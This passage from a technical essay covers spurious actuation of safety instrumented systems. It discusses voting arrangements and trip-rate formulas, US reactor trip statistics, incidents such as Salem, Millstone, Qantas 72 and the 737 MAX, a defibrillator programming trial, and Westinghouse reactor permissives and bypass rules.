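The independent term is small only because a tripped channel is repaired in 8 hours. If a tripped channel went unnoticed until the next annual test, about half a year later on average, independent pairs would cause about 0.005 trips a year, more than twice as many as the common causes. An alarm whenever channels disagree prevents this.

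The spurious trip rate of a whole function is the sum of the rates for its transmitters, logic solver and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen work through a function with 2oo4 transmitters, one logic solver and two valves voting 1oo2. The total is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one spurious trip every four years. Three-quarters of this comes from the valves closing independently, so adding transmitters or improving their voting would have almost no effect on the total. Rausand and Lundteigen conclude that common causes account for nearly all of the total, but that is true only of the transmitters' share, not of the whole function.

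The valves are also the hardest part to improve. Rausand and Lundteigen expect that 2oo2 voting, in which both valves must close to stop the flow, would probably not meet the required reliability. They rule out 2oo3 and 2oo4 arrangements of valves because of cost, maintenance, complexity and sometimes weight. The remaining options are a valve with a lower failure rate and inspections for early signs of degradation.

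Designers need such calculations to comply with IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry. According to Ye, clause 10.3.2 of its first part requires the specification of each safety instrumented function to state a maximum allowable spurious trip rate, but neither IEC 61511 nor IEC 61508 gives a formula for checking a design against it. Ye finds that engineers often overlook this requirement because they concentrate on the PFD, which determines the safety integrity level (SIL), a reliability rating from 1 to 4. For functions with rare demands, SIL 2 requires a PFD between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², and SIL 3 one between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. In the example, 1oo2 and 2oo3 sensors both fall in the SIL 3 range and 2oo2 sensors in the SIL 2 range. If the specification required SIL 3 and allowed one spurious trip in fifty years, or 0.02 a year, only the 2oo3 group would meet both limits.

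### Where the published formulas disagree

There are several competing sets of formulas for calculating the rate of spurious activation. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) proposed a new set because of weaknesses in the earlier ones, basing it on a closer account of how failures are classified and how they spread from one element to the whole function. Qi, Kan and colleagues later offered another set for any KooN arrangement in *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* (2020). The formulas differ partly because each method treats common causes differently and counts different failures.

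For 1oo2 voting, the choice of method makes little difference. Lundteigen and Rausand's comparison of methods gives (2 − β)S, the formula in the table above. Ye and the PDS method, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, use 2S. The technical report of the International Society of Automation (ISA) adds common causes to this, which gives (2 + β)S if detected faults are ignored. In the example, the three formulas give 0.085, 0.088 and 0.090 trips a year.

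Lundteigen and Rausand themselves are uneasy about the lowest figure. The same reasoning applied to 1oo3 voting gives (3 − 2β)S, which they call slightly odd because it implies that common causes reduce the number of trips. They prefer 3S. But the reduction makes sense if each channel's failure rate stays fixed, because a fault that activates three channels at once causes one trip instead of the three that separate faults would have caused.

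With 2oo3 voting, the simple β model and the PDS method differ by a factor of about two. The simple β model assumes that a common cause always affects every channel. The PDS method multiplies β by a factor that depends on the vote, and Vatn's table gives 2.0 for 2oo3 and 0.5 for 1oo3. These values would follow if β described how often two particular channels fail together, and half of those failures also reached the third channel. All three channels would then fail together half as often as a particular pair does. Each of the three pairs would fail without the third channel equally often, so failures of at least two channels would be twice as frequent as failures of a particular pair (3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2).

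In the example, the PDS factor doubles the 2oo3 trip rate to 0.0044 a year, which is still far below the rate for 1oo2. Its effect on the PFD is more serious. The 2oo3 PFD rises from 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, while the 1oo2 figure does not change. This makes 2oo3 voting about twice as likely as 1oo2 to miss a demand, instead of 19% more likely. The small increase in PFD from adding a third transmitter and requiring a second vote is therefore partly a result of using the β model.

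Methods also differ on whether to count detected dangerous failures. The ISA report and Lundteigen and Rausand's textbook include them, and the PDS formula does not. In Rausand and Lundteigen's worked function, these failures account for 0.30 of the 0.35 trips per million hours from the transmitters, so leaving them out would lower that rate by a factor of seven. Whether to count them depends on the plant, because they cause trips only if the logic solver is programmed to shut down when it detects them.

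Some differences between the formulas are mistakes. Ye points out that 2oo4 voting avoids a spurious trip only if at least three of the four channels give no false trip signal, and that the ISA formula does not account for this.

All these methods need a value for β, which is poorly known for spurious failures. IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating β for dangerous failures, but Lundteigen and Rausand doubt that it suits spurious ones, because the causes differ. Corrosion or debris can make a valve stick open, while a hydraulic fluid leak makes it close. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its β values and equipment checklists on operating experience, a better foundation than judgement alone. Since the 2oo3 trip rate is nearly proportional to β, a factor-of-two error in β matters as much as the choice between the simple model and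 PDS.

### Other remedies and what they cost

If common causes dominate, reducing them is the most useful remedy for a voted group. Engineers can use transmitters of different makes, separate their power supplies, and have different technicians calibrate them on different days. In the example, lowering β from 5% to 2.5% for both kinds of failure halves the 2oo3 trip rate and cuts the PFD from 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Few other remedies improve both figures. These measures mainly require more money, spare parts and training, though mixed equipment also gives technicians more ways to make a mistake.

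**Setpoint margins.** Moving a setpoint away from normal operation prevents trips in ordinary disturbances. Lowering the Westinghouse plant's injection setpoint from 1807 to 1780 psig would leave 27 psi more room for a harmless dip but take the same amount from the allowance between the setpoint and the analytical limit. Engineers can recover the allowance with more accurate transmitters or a new accident analysis that justifies a lower limit. Without either, a transmitter that reads slightly high could start injection too late.

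A time delay lets the protection logic ignore a signal that lasts less than a second or two, which prevents trips caused by electrical spikes and brief pressure waves. In a real accident, the whole delay is added to the response time. If the pressure falls by 20 psi a second, a two-second delay lets it fall another 40 psi before the pumps receive the signal, just as a setpoint 40 psi lower would. In a slow leak where the pressure falls by 1 psi a second, the delay still adds two seconds, but the lower setpoint adds forty. A delay is therefore the better choice against brief false signals, provided that the fastest accident in the safety analysis leaves enough time for it.

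**Signal validation.** A logic solver can compare channels and reject a reading that is out of range, frozen or far from the rest. The designer must then decide how the vote treats the rejected channel. Removing it from a 2oo3 group leaves a 2oo2 vote, which in the example raises the PFD from 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.5 × 10⁻³ until the channel is repaired. Counting it as a vote to trip leaves a 1oo2 vote, which has a low PFD but a higher trip rate. If an accident starts near one sensor, validation may reject the only correct reading because it disagrees with the others.

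Clearer procedures, better labels and a check by a second person prevent slips during testing without weakening protection. Technicians can also bypass a channel during its test. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, accept that a bypass may be necessary to avoid disturbing the process, and treat setting, resetting and tracking bypasses as part of normal operation. A bypass weakens protection until somebody removes it, which they may forget to do.

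Testing less often reduces the opportunities for slips, but dangerous failures then stay hidden for longer. With a test every two years instead of every year, the PFD of the example's 2oo3 group rises to 7.2 × 10⁻⁴, two and a half times the original figure. The formula for the trip rate does not contain the test interval, so the calculated rate does not fall. Rausand and Lundteigen note that tests cannot reveal in advance that a valve will close by itself.

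A partial stroke test moves a valve a little way without closing it, so it doesn't interrupt production. In one example, the test detects 48% of the valve's hidden dangerous failures. Adding it to the annual full test reduces the valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) by 44%, from 0.035 to 0.020. A plant could instead use it to run full tests less often without raising the PFD. It cannot replace full tests, because it does not show whether the valve closes completely or leaks when closed.

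Some automatic trips protect equipment or come a few seconds before another trip would, and the accident analysis does not rely on them. Removing such a trip eliminates every spurious actuation it could cause, including those from common causes. However, the plant loses a backup that might have helped if the remaining trip failed or in an accident the analysis did not foresee. A trip that matters only in some operating modes needs to be blocked in the others instead of removed.

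Voting between channels and testing them against their setpoints are unlikely to find errors in the logic. Pakonen and colleagues instead used model checking, in which software examines every possible behaviour of a model of the logic for violations of a stated property. An engineer can specify, for instance, that a pump must never start unless one of its initiating conditions is present. Model checking does not slow the protection system's response, but it can find only violations of properties that engineers specify, and the model may differ from the plant equipment.

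### Reactor trips in the United States since 1980

The long record of trips at American reactors shows how far the trip rate can fall in practice, although it counts needed and unneeded trips together. The usual measure is the number of unplanned trips, also called scrams, per 7,000 hours with the reactor critical. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), 7,000 hours represents a year of critical operation at a typical plant.

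The median plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic trips in 1980 and none in 2000. Because it is not a whole number, the 1980 figure is probably a rate, presumably per 7,000 critical hours. Most of the improvement came early. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) reported from the institute's figures that the industry had cut automatic trips by almost 90% by 1995. The median has been of little use since then because it cannot show any improvement beyond zero. It was zero in 2005 for the eighth time in nine years, according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear Energy Industry Maintains Near-Record Levels of Safety and Operating Performance*.

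Fleet totals, which include trips that operators start by hand, are more informative. The Nuclear Energy Institute counts 285 trips in 1988, 145 in 1994 and 90 in 1997. The total stayed mostly between 60 and 90 from 2004 to 2015, then fell to 38 in 2017. It was 48 in 2019, about a sixth of the 1988 figure.

The reactors also ran for many more hours by the end of that period, so the rate fell further than the count. Assuming about 109 reactors were critical for two-thirds of 1988 and about 97 were critical for 93% of 2019, the rate fell from roughly 3 trips per 7,000 critical hours to roughly 0.4, a factor of about seven. These are estimates because the numbers of reactors and operating hours are approximate.

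More recent counts suggest that the rate has levelled off. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 779 trips from 2011 to some point in 2026, 464 automatic and 315 manual. Its peak of 69 in 2013 matches the institute's figure for that year. If the two counts also agree in other years, that leaves about 44 trips a year for 2020 to 2025, again roughly 0.4 per 7,000 critical hours. The tally lists 19 trips so far in 2026, but the year is too incomplete to show a change.

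Since 2011, NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* has counted trips by reviewing individual event reports, and it includes some that might not meet the definitions used for regulatory reporting or for NRC's oversight indicator. Actuations of other safety systems are rarer. In the 2007 fiscal year, NRC counted about 25 of them across roughly 104 reactors, compared with about 50 unplanned automatic trips.

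The Nuclear Energy Institute attributes part of the fall in trips to better equipment management, particularly a campaign against single-point vulnerabilities, where the failure of one component can trip the reactor. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up to evaluate its own plants, started the campaign. In its contribution to NRC's 2026 report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, INPO credits plant evaluations, peer reviews, self-assessments and imitation of better-performing plants for improvements in safety and reliability, including a marked drop in unplanned shutdowns.

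Both organisations represent the industry whose achievements they describe, and neither separates the effect of one measure from another. The causes they give are plausible, since removing a single-point vulnerability, like 2oo3 voting among sensors, keeps one failure from tripping the plant. But the totals also include trips that protected the plant from a real disturbance, and a more reliable plant has fewer of those too. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023) found a statistically significant decline in general transients at pressurised water reactors between 2013 and 2022, which suggests that some of the recent improvement came from fewer disturbances rather than better protection systems.

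The institute's figures give some evidence that trips did not fall mainly because plants made their protection less ready to act. The institute ran NRC's risk models for six types of plant with older and newer data. In the newer data, the events that start an accident sequence were on average a third as frequent, and component failure rates were half as high. Equipment was out of service for testing and maintenance slightly more often, because plants now do more of this work while running, but the calculated frequency of core damage still fell by a factor of about four.

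## The harm that unneeded actuations do

Most spurious trips at a power plant stop production for a few days and cause some wear on the equipment. A few unneeded actuations have damaged plants or injured or killed people. The harm depends on what the action does to a healthy plant, vehicle or patient, and on how soon somebody can stop it.

### Injection that fills the pressuriser

The steam at the top of the pressuriser cushions a cooling circuit that is otherwise full of water. When water enters the circuit or expands, the steam compresses and the pressure rises only gently. If emergency injection starts without a leak, the incoming water compresses the steam until the pressure opens the relief valves. If the pumps keep running, the steam disappears and the pressuriser becomes "water-solid". Water then has to leave through the valves as fast as the pumps push it in.

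The pressuriser has two kinds of valve for relieving pressure. Power-operated relief valves open first, and operators can shut a block valve in the same pipe if one sticks open. The safety valves open at a higher pressure and have no block valve. They were typically not designed to pass water, according to Westinghouse's *Inadvertent ECCS Actuation at Power* (1993), a letter from the reactor's designer to the plants that use it. If a safety valve passes water and then fails to close, it leaves an opening in the cooling circuit that operators cannot shut. The injection has then caused a small loss-of-coolant accident, which is the kind of accident it was designed to deal with.

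American design rules are supposed to prevent a needless injection from leading to a more serious event. Samuel Miranda, then a reviewer at the NRC, explained the classes of event to the agency's advisers in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal-Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2007). Condition II events can happen in any calendar year, Condition III events can happen in the lifetime of a plant, and Condition IV events are the worst that designers must consider. Needless injection is a Condition II event, and under the 1973 industry standard such an event must not develop into a Condition III or IV event unless something else fails independently.

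To meet that standard, Westinghouse had assumed that operators would stop the pumps within about ten minutes, and calculated that the pressuriser would not fill before then. In 1993 it found that at some plants the pressuriser could fill sooner. The original analysts had mainly wanted to show that the circuit stayed below its design pressure and the fuel cladding stayed intact, and assumptions cautious for those purposes are not necessarily cautious about how fast the pressuriser fills.

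A supplement in October 1994 made the estimate worse for plants that run a positive displacement pump in normal operation, because they would receive about 100 extra gallons a minute during a needless injection. It also made the criterion easier to meet, because Westinghouse now accepted a full pressuriser as long as no water went through the safety valves. One working power-operated valve is enough to prevent that. But plants sometimes shut the block valves because a power-operated valve leaks, and the operators would then have to reopen a block valve in time.

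The pressuriser at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey had already filled by the date of the supplement. *Plant Transient Initially Caused by the Loss of Circulating Water Pumps*, an international event rating copied by the Dutch documentation centre Laka, gives the sequence. On 7 April 1994 the reactor was at 73% power when marsh grass from the Delaware river clogged the turbine condenser's cooling-water intake. The operators cut power to 7%, which automatically restored the low-power trip setpoint of 25%. The reactor had cooled too far, so an operator withdrew control rods to warm it, power rose to 25% and the reactor tripped. A combined signal of high steam flow and low coolant temperature immediately triggered injection.

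The injection was unnecessary because there was no accident. The NRC inspection team found that the logic had responded as expected to short signals and would have worked properly in a real accident. The cooling circuit filled with water, and without the steam cushion, pressure swings opened the power-operated valves more than 200 times. These valves kept working, and the safety valves never opened. Before restart, the plant replaced valve parts that showed wear or damage. Brockman, who headed the NRC's incident response branch, reported the event to the International Atomic Energy Agency as level 1 on the INES scale.

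On the morning of 17 April 2005, a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that can grow out of tin plating, shorted a Westinghouse logic card to ground at Millstone Unit 3 in Connecticut. The card was part of the logic that processes the channels' votes, so working pressure transmitters could not override the fault. The plant was at full power and steam pressure was normal, but the train A logic produced a signal for low steam line pressure. The reactor tripped, the main steam isolation valves closed and train A's injection pumps started.

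According to NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2006), the trip came at 08:29. The crew found one train injecting and started the other by hand. By 08:40 the pressure had reached 2350 pounds per square inch absolute and both power-operated relief valves were opening and closing. The crew ended the injection at 09:13, 44 minutes after it began. Again the safety valves stayed shut, though both relief valves leaked slightly afterwards. According to Meyer's *The "Tin Whisker Event"* (2005), an informal, unofficial account, the pressuriser filled completely with water and water passed through both relief valves. In the crew's log, the pressuriser level came back on scale only at 10:15, which is consistent with Meyer's account.

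The most visible damage was to two valves in the charging system, which supplies the injection water. They began to leak into the auxiliary building at about 60 gallons a minute. Meyer attributes the leak to a pressure surge when valves changed position, and puts the spill at about 1,000 gallons. NRC (2005) reported that releases were well below the limits, and gave its preliminary inspection findings the lowest of four ratings.

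Both plants filled up but stopped one step short of the outcome Westinghouse had described. The two events show that needless injection can use up a plant's margins within minutes. Water did not reach a safety valve at either plant, so the events don't show that one would have stuck open.

How much weight that last step deserves is still disputed. In December 2005 the NRC issued Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-29, a notice to licensees, because some of them had applied to raise reactor power and failed to demonstrate that ordinary events would not develop into more serious ones. NRC's *Anticipated Transients That Could Develop Into More Serious Events* (2015) announced a draft revision that went further, and said that these licensees were not complying with several of the agency's design criteria. The agency then withdrew both documents. NRC's *Withdrawal of Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-29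 and its Draft Revision 1* (2019) explains only in general terms that some of the positions needed clarification, had lost the staff's support or amounted to new policy.

After leaving the NRC, Miranda objected in *Braidwood & Byron* (2019) to the withdrawal of its warning. By his account, NRC staff cited several tests in the memorandum behind the withdrawal in which safety valves were likely to suffer damage from water. They also rejected a claim that the valves can reliably pass water, which was made when the NRC decided an appeal by the plant operator Exelon. When Miranda requested the memorandum, the agency blacked out 18 of the 19 staff positions listed in it. Miranda had worked on these rules and was arguing for them, and a campaign group published his letter. But if he describes the memorandum correctly, the NRC withdrew its warning without settling the technical concern behind it.

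### Nose-down commands from false sensor readings

An unneeded injection does its harm over minutes, so the crew has time to stop it, but an unneeded movement of an aircraft's flight controls can hurt people within a second or two.

On 7 October 2008 Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. The aircraft measures its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, through three separate units. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the flight control computers push the nose down before that happens. One unit began to send brief false spikes, some showing an angle of about 50 degrees when the true angle was around 2. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 final report concluded that the unit had probably labelled values of one quantity as another.

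The computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. To guard against spikes, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds if either sensor departed too far from the median of all three. They then went back to the current average, so a second spike that arrived at that moment entered the calculation unchecked. This happened twice within three minutes. The first time, the nose dropped to more than 8 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet, throwing people and loose objects against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, twelve people seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia.

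The Bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340. The aircraft had plenty of height to recover. Much of the harm depended on timing, because meals were over, some people were standing, and more than 60 of those seated had not fastened their seat belts.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a much simpler flaw in its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added to meet handling rules at high angles of attack. MCAS was not formally a stall protection system, but it worked like one. When the measured angle exceeded a threshold with the flaps up and the autopilot off, it moved the tailplane to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. With this 1oo1 voting, a single false reading could activate the system.

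On 29 October 2018 the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 report that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain trimmed it back up, and about five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS acted again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the reading from the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees just after take-off, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators attributed the reading to an electrical fault, while American investigators attributed it to a bird strike.

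During certification, Boeing rated unneeded MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within three seconds. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a crew flying the same aircraft with the same false reading switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots also switched it off, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

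The redesign that American regulators approved in 2020 changes when MCAS activates more than what it does. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once per high-angle event, and pilots can always counter it with the control column. In plant terms, Boeing replaced 1oo1 voting with 2oo2 and limited the damage a false activation can do. Requiring both sensors to agree makes MCAS more likely to be unavailable when it is wanted, which the regulators could accept because the aircraft remains flyable without it.

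### Whether needless starts teach operators to override real ones

Operators overrode a real actuation in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people commonly cite as a case of operators switching off protection they no longer believed. A relief valve on the pressuriser had stuck open, and the pressure fell. About two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps started and delivered roughly 1,000 gallons a minute. Within a few minutes an operator had stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The core later overheated and partly melted. In October 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the pumps running.

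The Commission, however, attributed the operators' action to the rising water level in the pressuriser and to their training, not to a history of false starts. Steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the pressuriser, and instructors had taught the operators never to let it "go solid", or fill completely with water. They therefore cut off an injection they needed, trying to avoid the harm that an unneeded one can do. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had done the same in 1977, also with a stuck valve and a rising level, which suggests a common error in training more than one crew's experience of its own alarms.

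At Three Mile Island, the operators had lost some trust in an instrument. The pipe behind the relief valve was hot, which they should have taken as a sign that the valve was open. They discounted the reading because a valve there had been leaking for weeks and the pipe was always hot. More than 100 alarms also sounded in the first few minutes, and the crew could not silence the unimportant ones.

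Laboratory research supports the idea that people stop responding to unreliable alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, interrupted students during a demanding task with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they responded about a quarter of the time to an alarm that was true a quarter of the time. The stakes in such an experiment are much lower than at a reactor, though, and the alarms come far more often than injections do.

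Evidence from real work is less clear. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined several hundred alerts of converging aircraft at five American control centres. Nearly half were false, yet controllers at the centres with more false alerts were neither slower nor less likely to respond. They could see the aircraft on their screens and had often begun to act before the alert. This suggests that independent information protects people from the effect of false alerts. The crew at Three Mile Island, by contrast, had no direct measurement of the water over the core.

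The evidence from Millstone is small and mixed. Millstone's *Sequence of Events from Crew Debrief* (2005) includes an admission of "complacency on believability of valve indicators". The steam safety valves had opened so often that morning that the crew stopped sending someone to check each time. But at the start, the same crew had trusted a false signal too much. They saw half of an injection and completed it by hand, as the emergency procedure required, which doubled the unneeded injection. Meyer adds that the operators' training had covered the Salem event.

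There is a fairly good case that false alarms weaken people's response to later alarms, but only a weak one that needless automatic starts lead operators to override needed ones. The weaker case relies mostly on an analogy with alarms, which is imperfect because an operator can ignore an alarm by doing nothing but must go to a switch to stop an injection. Plants also need these automatic starts too rarely for anyone to measure how often operators override them.

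### A randomised trial of stricter activation

Cardiologists have compared two activation rules on identical equipment and counted the outcomes, which engineers rarely get to do. The equipment was the implantable defibrillator, a device under the skin that monitors the heart. When it detects a dangerously fast rhythm in the heart's lower chambers, it delivers a burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock. Harmless fast rhythms, including some that start in the upper chambers, can also trigger it. Doctors call the response to a harmless rhythm inappropriate therapy, the equivalent of an unneeded actuation.

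*Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (Moss et al., 2012) reports the MADIT-RIT trial, which randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming an implantable defibrillator. All the patients were at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, but none had yet had one. One group had conventional settings. In the second group the device treated only faster rhythms, and in the third it waited longer before acting. These two changes correspond to a setpoint margin and a time delay. The average follow-up was 1.4 years.

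| Programming | Patients | Heart rate (beats per minute) and delay before therapy | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | 170 or more, 2.5 seconds; 200 or more, 1 second | 105 (20%) | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | 500 | 200 or more, 2.5 seconds | 21 (4%) | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | 486 | 170 or more, 60 seconds; 200 or more, 12 seconds; 250 or more, 2.5 seconds | 26 (5%) | 21 (4.3%) |

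Both stricter settings cut the risk of a first inappropriate therapy by more than three-quarters. The risk of death was 55% lower in the high-rate group, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 76% lower. In the delayed group it was 44% lower, but the interval just included no difference. Fainting, which an untreated dangerous rhythm can cause, was no more common in either group.

Appropriate therapies fell too, from 22% of patients with conventional settings to 9% and 6%. If all of those treatments had been necessary, withholding so many should have led to more deaths. Many of the rhythms must have been about to stop by themselves. The device had measured them correctly and they met its criteria, so the actuations were valid in the NRC's terms, but the patients did not need them.

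The evidence that the stricter settings reduced deaths is weaker than the evidence that they reduced therapies. Only 71 patients died in all, death was a secondary outcome, and nobody has established how the conventional settings would have caused deaths. Most of the avoided therapies were pacing rather than shocks. Gasparini and colleagues (2013), who tested a longer detection time in 1,902 patients in the ADVANCE III trial, found 37% fewer therapies but no significant difference in deaths. It is safe to conclude that the stricter settings prevented many needless treatments without increasing deaths.

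The trial matters outside medicine because it disproves the claim that making a protection system slower or harder to trigger must make people less safe. It also shows that default settings can trigger far too readily for decades without anyone noticing, because each needless therapy looks like the device doing its job. Engineers cannot use the trial to choose a setpoint, though. The delay worked because many fast heart rhythms end on their own within a minute, whereas a broken pipe does not repair itself. The doctors could also see whether stricter settings did harm, because dangerous rhythms are common enough in such patients to count. In the NRC's model of Millstone 3, a small loss-of-coolant accident occurs about once in 2,500 years. At that rate, the entire American fleet of about 95 reactors would have one about every 25 years, too rarely for any trial to reveal that a stricter rule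 had begun to miss them.

### When a needless trip is the safe error

Many engineers accept that unneeded actuations do harm but still regard a needless trip as the safe error. For reactor trips they are mostly right, and the NRC's Millstone analysis can be used to calculate the risk roughly. It estimates the chance of core damage after such a trip, given what had already failed, at about 1.9 in a million for an ordinary reactor trip with all the equipment available.

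Needless injection adds a path to core damage that an ordinary trip does not have. The NRC analysts assumed that operators would fail to stop the pumps once in 500 times, and that this would cause a small leak through a relief valve, which would lead to core damage about once in 900 times. This path accounts for more than half of the total risk of 4.1 in a million. At Millstone a steam-driven feedwater pump had also failed, which raised the total to 7.6 in a million, enough for the NRC to keep the event in its database of accident precursors.

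These numbers are still small compared with the harm from a missed demand. Suppose every small loss-of-coolant accident would destroy the core without injection, and a plant has one such accident in 2,500 years. The plant would need about a hundred needless injections a year, far more than real plants have, before they did as much harm to the core as the injection system prevents. The comparison leaves out spills, repairs and lost production, but it justifies reactor designers' preference for an extra injection over a missing one.

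The calculation works because of the state the plant ends up in. Provided the feedwater pumps keep removing heat, a reactor with its rods inserted can stay shut down for as long as it needs to, and the operators have time to correct a mistake. The same reasoning fails for an aircraft in flight, which has no such state. Putting the nose down is safe only if the wing is really about to stall. Hard braking is safe for a car on an empty road but not with a lorry close behind. Pumps that inject into a full circuit are safe for roughly ten minutes, depending on the plant, and after that only if a relief valve works or somebody stops them.

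A state that is safe in one operating mode may be unsafe in another. Closing the valves that isolate the heat removal system protects a hot reactor from a leak, but when the reactor is cold and its vessel is open, closing them can stop the only cooling the fuel has. A designer who assumes that an unneeded trip errs on the safe side therefore has to check that assumption separately for every mode in which the function remains active.

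## How interlocks switch protection on and off by operating mode

Most protective functions are useless or harmful in some operating modes, so they need interlocks that disable them in those modes and restore them in time for the others. American reactors are subject to fairly strict rules about when protection may be switched off and what must happen when the conditions that allowed it end.

### From a list of accidents to a permissive

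The design starts with a list of accidents for each operating mode. IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, requires this list, according to NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007). The older IEEE 279 (1971) required a statement of the plant conditions that need protective action, according to NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015). At full power, the list includes a broken pipe and a stopped coolant pump. During start-up, an important entry is the unintended withdrawal of control rods, which makes power rise too fast. In cold shutdown, an important entry is high pressure, because cold vessel steel can be brittle.

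The designers then decide which functions each accident requires. The Westinghouse plant in NRC's training manual has four coolant loops. If one loop loses flow at high power, the reactor has to trip. Below 39% power, the design allows the reactor to keep running on the other three loops, so a trip would be unnecessary.

The logic needs a permissive to turn the function off below 39%, so the designers have to find a measurement that distinguishes the two states. Under IEEE 603, designers should preferably use direct measurements for all inputs to a safety system. They may use an indirect one, such as pump speed in place of flow, if they show that it represents the wanted quantity in every event. Reactor power is a good permissive for the loss-of-flow trip because the need for cooling depends on it.

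Finally, the designers specify what the logic does when the permissive condition ends. Power may rise past 39% while the trip is still off, and the operators may be busy with something else.

### What IEEE 603 requires of a bypass

The standard's clause on operating bypasses requires the safety system to automatically prevent activation of a bypass or start the protective action when the permissive condition does not hold. If the condition ends while a bypass is active, the system must automatically remove the bypass, bring the plant back to permitted conditions, or start the protective action.

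Suppose one coolant pump stops at 30% power and the operators then raise power past 39%. A system could meet the standard by restoring the loss-of-flow trip, by inserting control rods until power is below 39% again, or by tripping the reactor directly. The Westinghouse logic restores the trip, and because the flow in one loop is already low, the reactor trips immediately.

The NRC interprets "automatically" to mean that the operator has no role in removing the bypass, so an alarm with a written instruction to unblock the function would not be enough. The operator may still act to prevent an unneeded actuation, which in practice means setting the block.

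Similarly, when an operating mode requires a different setpoint rather than a block, NRC expects the more restrictive setpoint to be selected automatically when plant conditions require it. NRC's early review plan *Reactor Trip System* (1975) directed reviewers to examine the manual selector switches that reset trip levels for modes other than full power.

Plants with construction permits issued from 1971 until May 1999 may follow either IEEE 279 or IEEE 603, and later applicants must follow IEEE 603. The choice makes little difference to whether operating bypasses must be removed automatically, because the NRC traces that requirement to IEEE 279.

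IEEE 603 separately treats maintenance bypasses, which take a channel out of service while the plant still needs the safety function. Designers therefore have to make sure enough channels remain to perform it. At Combustion Engineering plants, according to the NRC, an interlock prevents technicians from bypassing the same measurement in two channels at once. The bypassed channel still shows whether it would have tripped.

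The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two boiling water reactors planned in Texas, describes a similar arrangement. A key switch takes one of four divisions of trip logic out of service, which leaves a two-out-of-three vote, and interlocks then disable the switches for the other three divisions. Plant measurements such as pressure and power don't show whether a repair is finished, so staff have to end a maintenance bypass themselves, following the technical specifications, which are the operating rules in the plant's licence.

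### A start-up and a cooldown

Westinghouse labels its permissives with the letter P and a number. The table gives the main ones for NRC's example plant, but setpoints vary between plants. Three sets of neutron detectors, called the source, intermediate and power ranges, monitor the reactor from shutdown to full power. Intermediate-range readings are in amperes because the detector produces a small current.

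| Permissive | Condition for blocking | Function | Who blocks it | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-6 | 1 of 2 intermediate-range channels above 10⁻¹⁰ amperes | Source-range trip at 100,000 counts a second | Operator | Both channels below 10⁻¹⁰ amperes |
| P-7 | Reactor and turbine both below 10% power | "At-power" trips, including low pressuriser pressure, high pressuriser level and low flow in two loops | Logic | Reactor or turbine above 10% |
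| P-8 | Reactor below 39% power | Trip on low flow in one loop | Logic | 2 of 4 power-range channels above 39% |
| P-9 (some plants) | Reactor below 50% power | Reactor trip when the turbine trips | Logic | 2 of 4 power-range channels above 50% |
| P-10 | 2 of 4 power-range channels at 10% or more | Intermediate-range trip and low power-range trip, both at 25% | Operator | 3 of 4 channels below 10% |
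| P-11 | 2 of 3 pressure channels below 1915 psig | Injection on low pressuriser pressure | Operator | 2 of 3 channels above 1915 psig |
| P-12 | 2 of 4 coolant temperatures below 553 °F (289 °C) | Injection on high steam flow | Operator | 3 of 4 temperatures above 553 °F |

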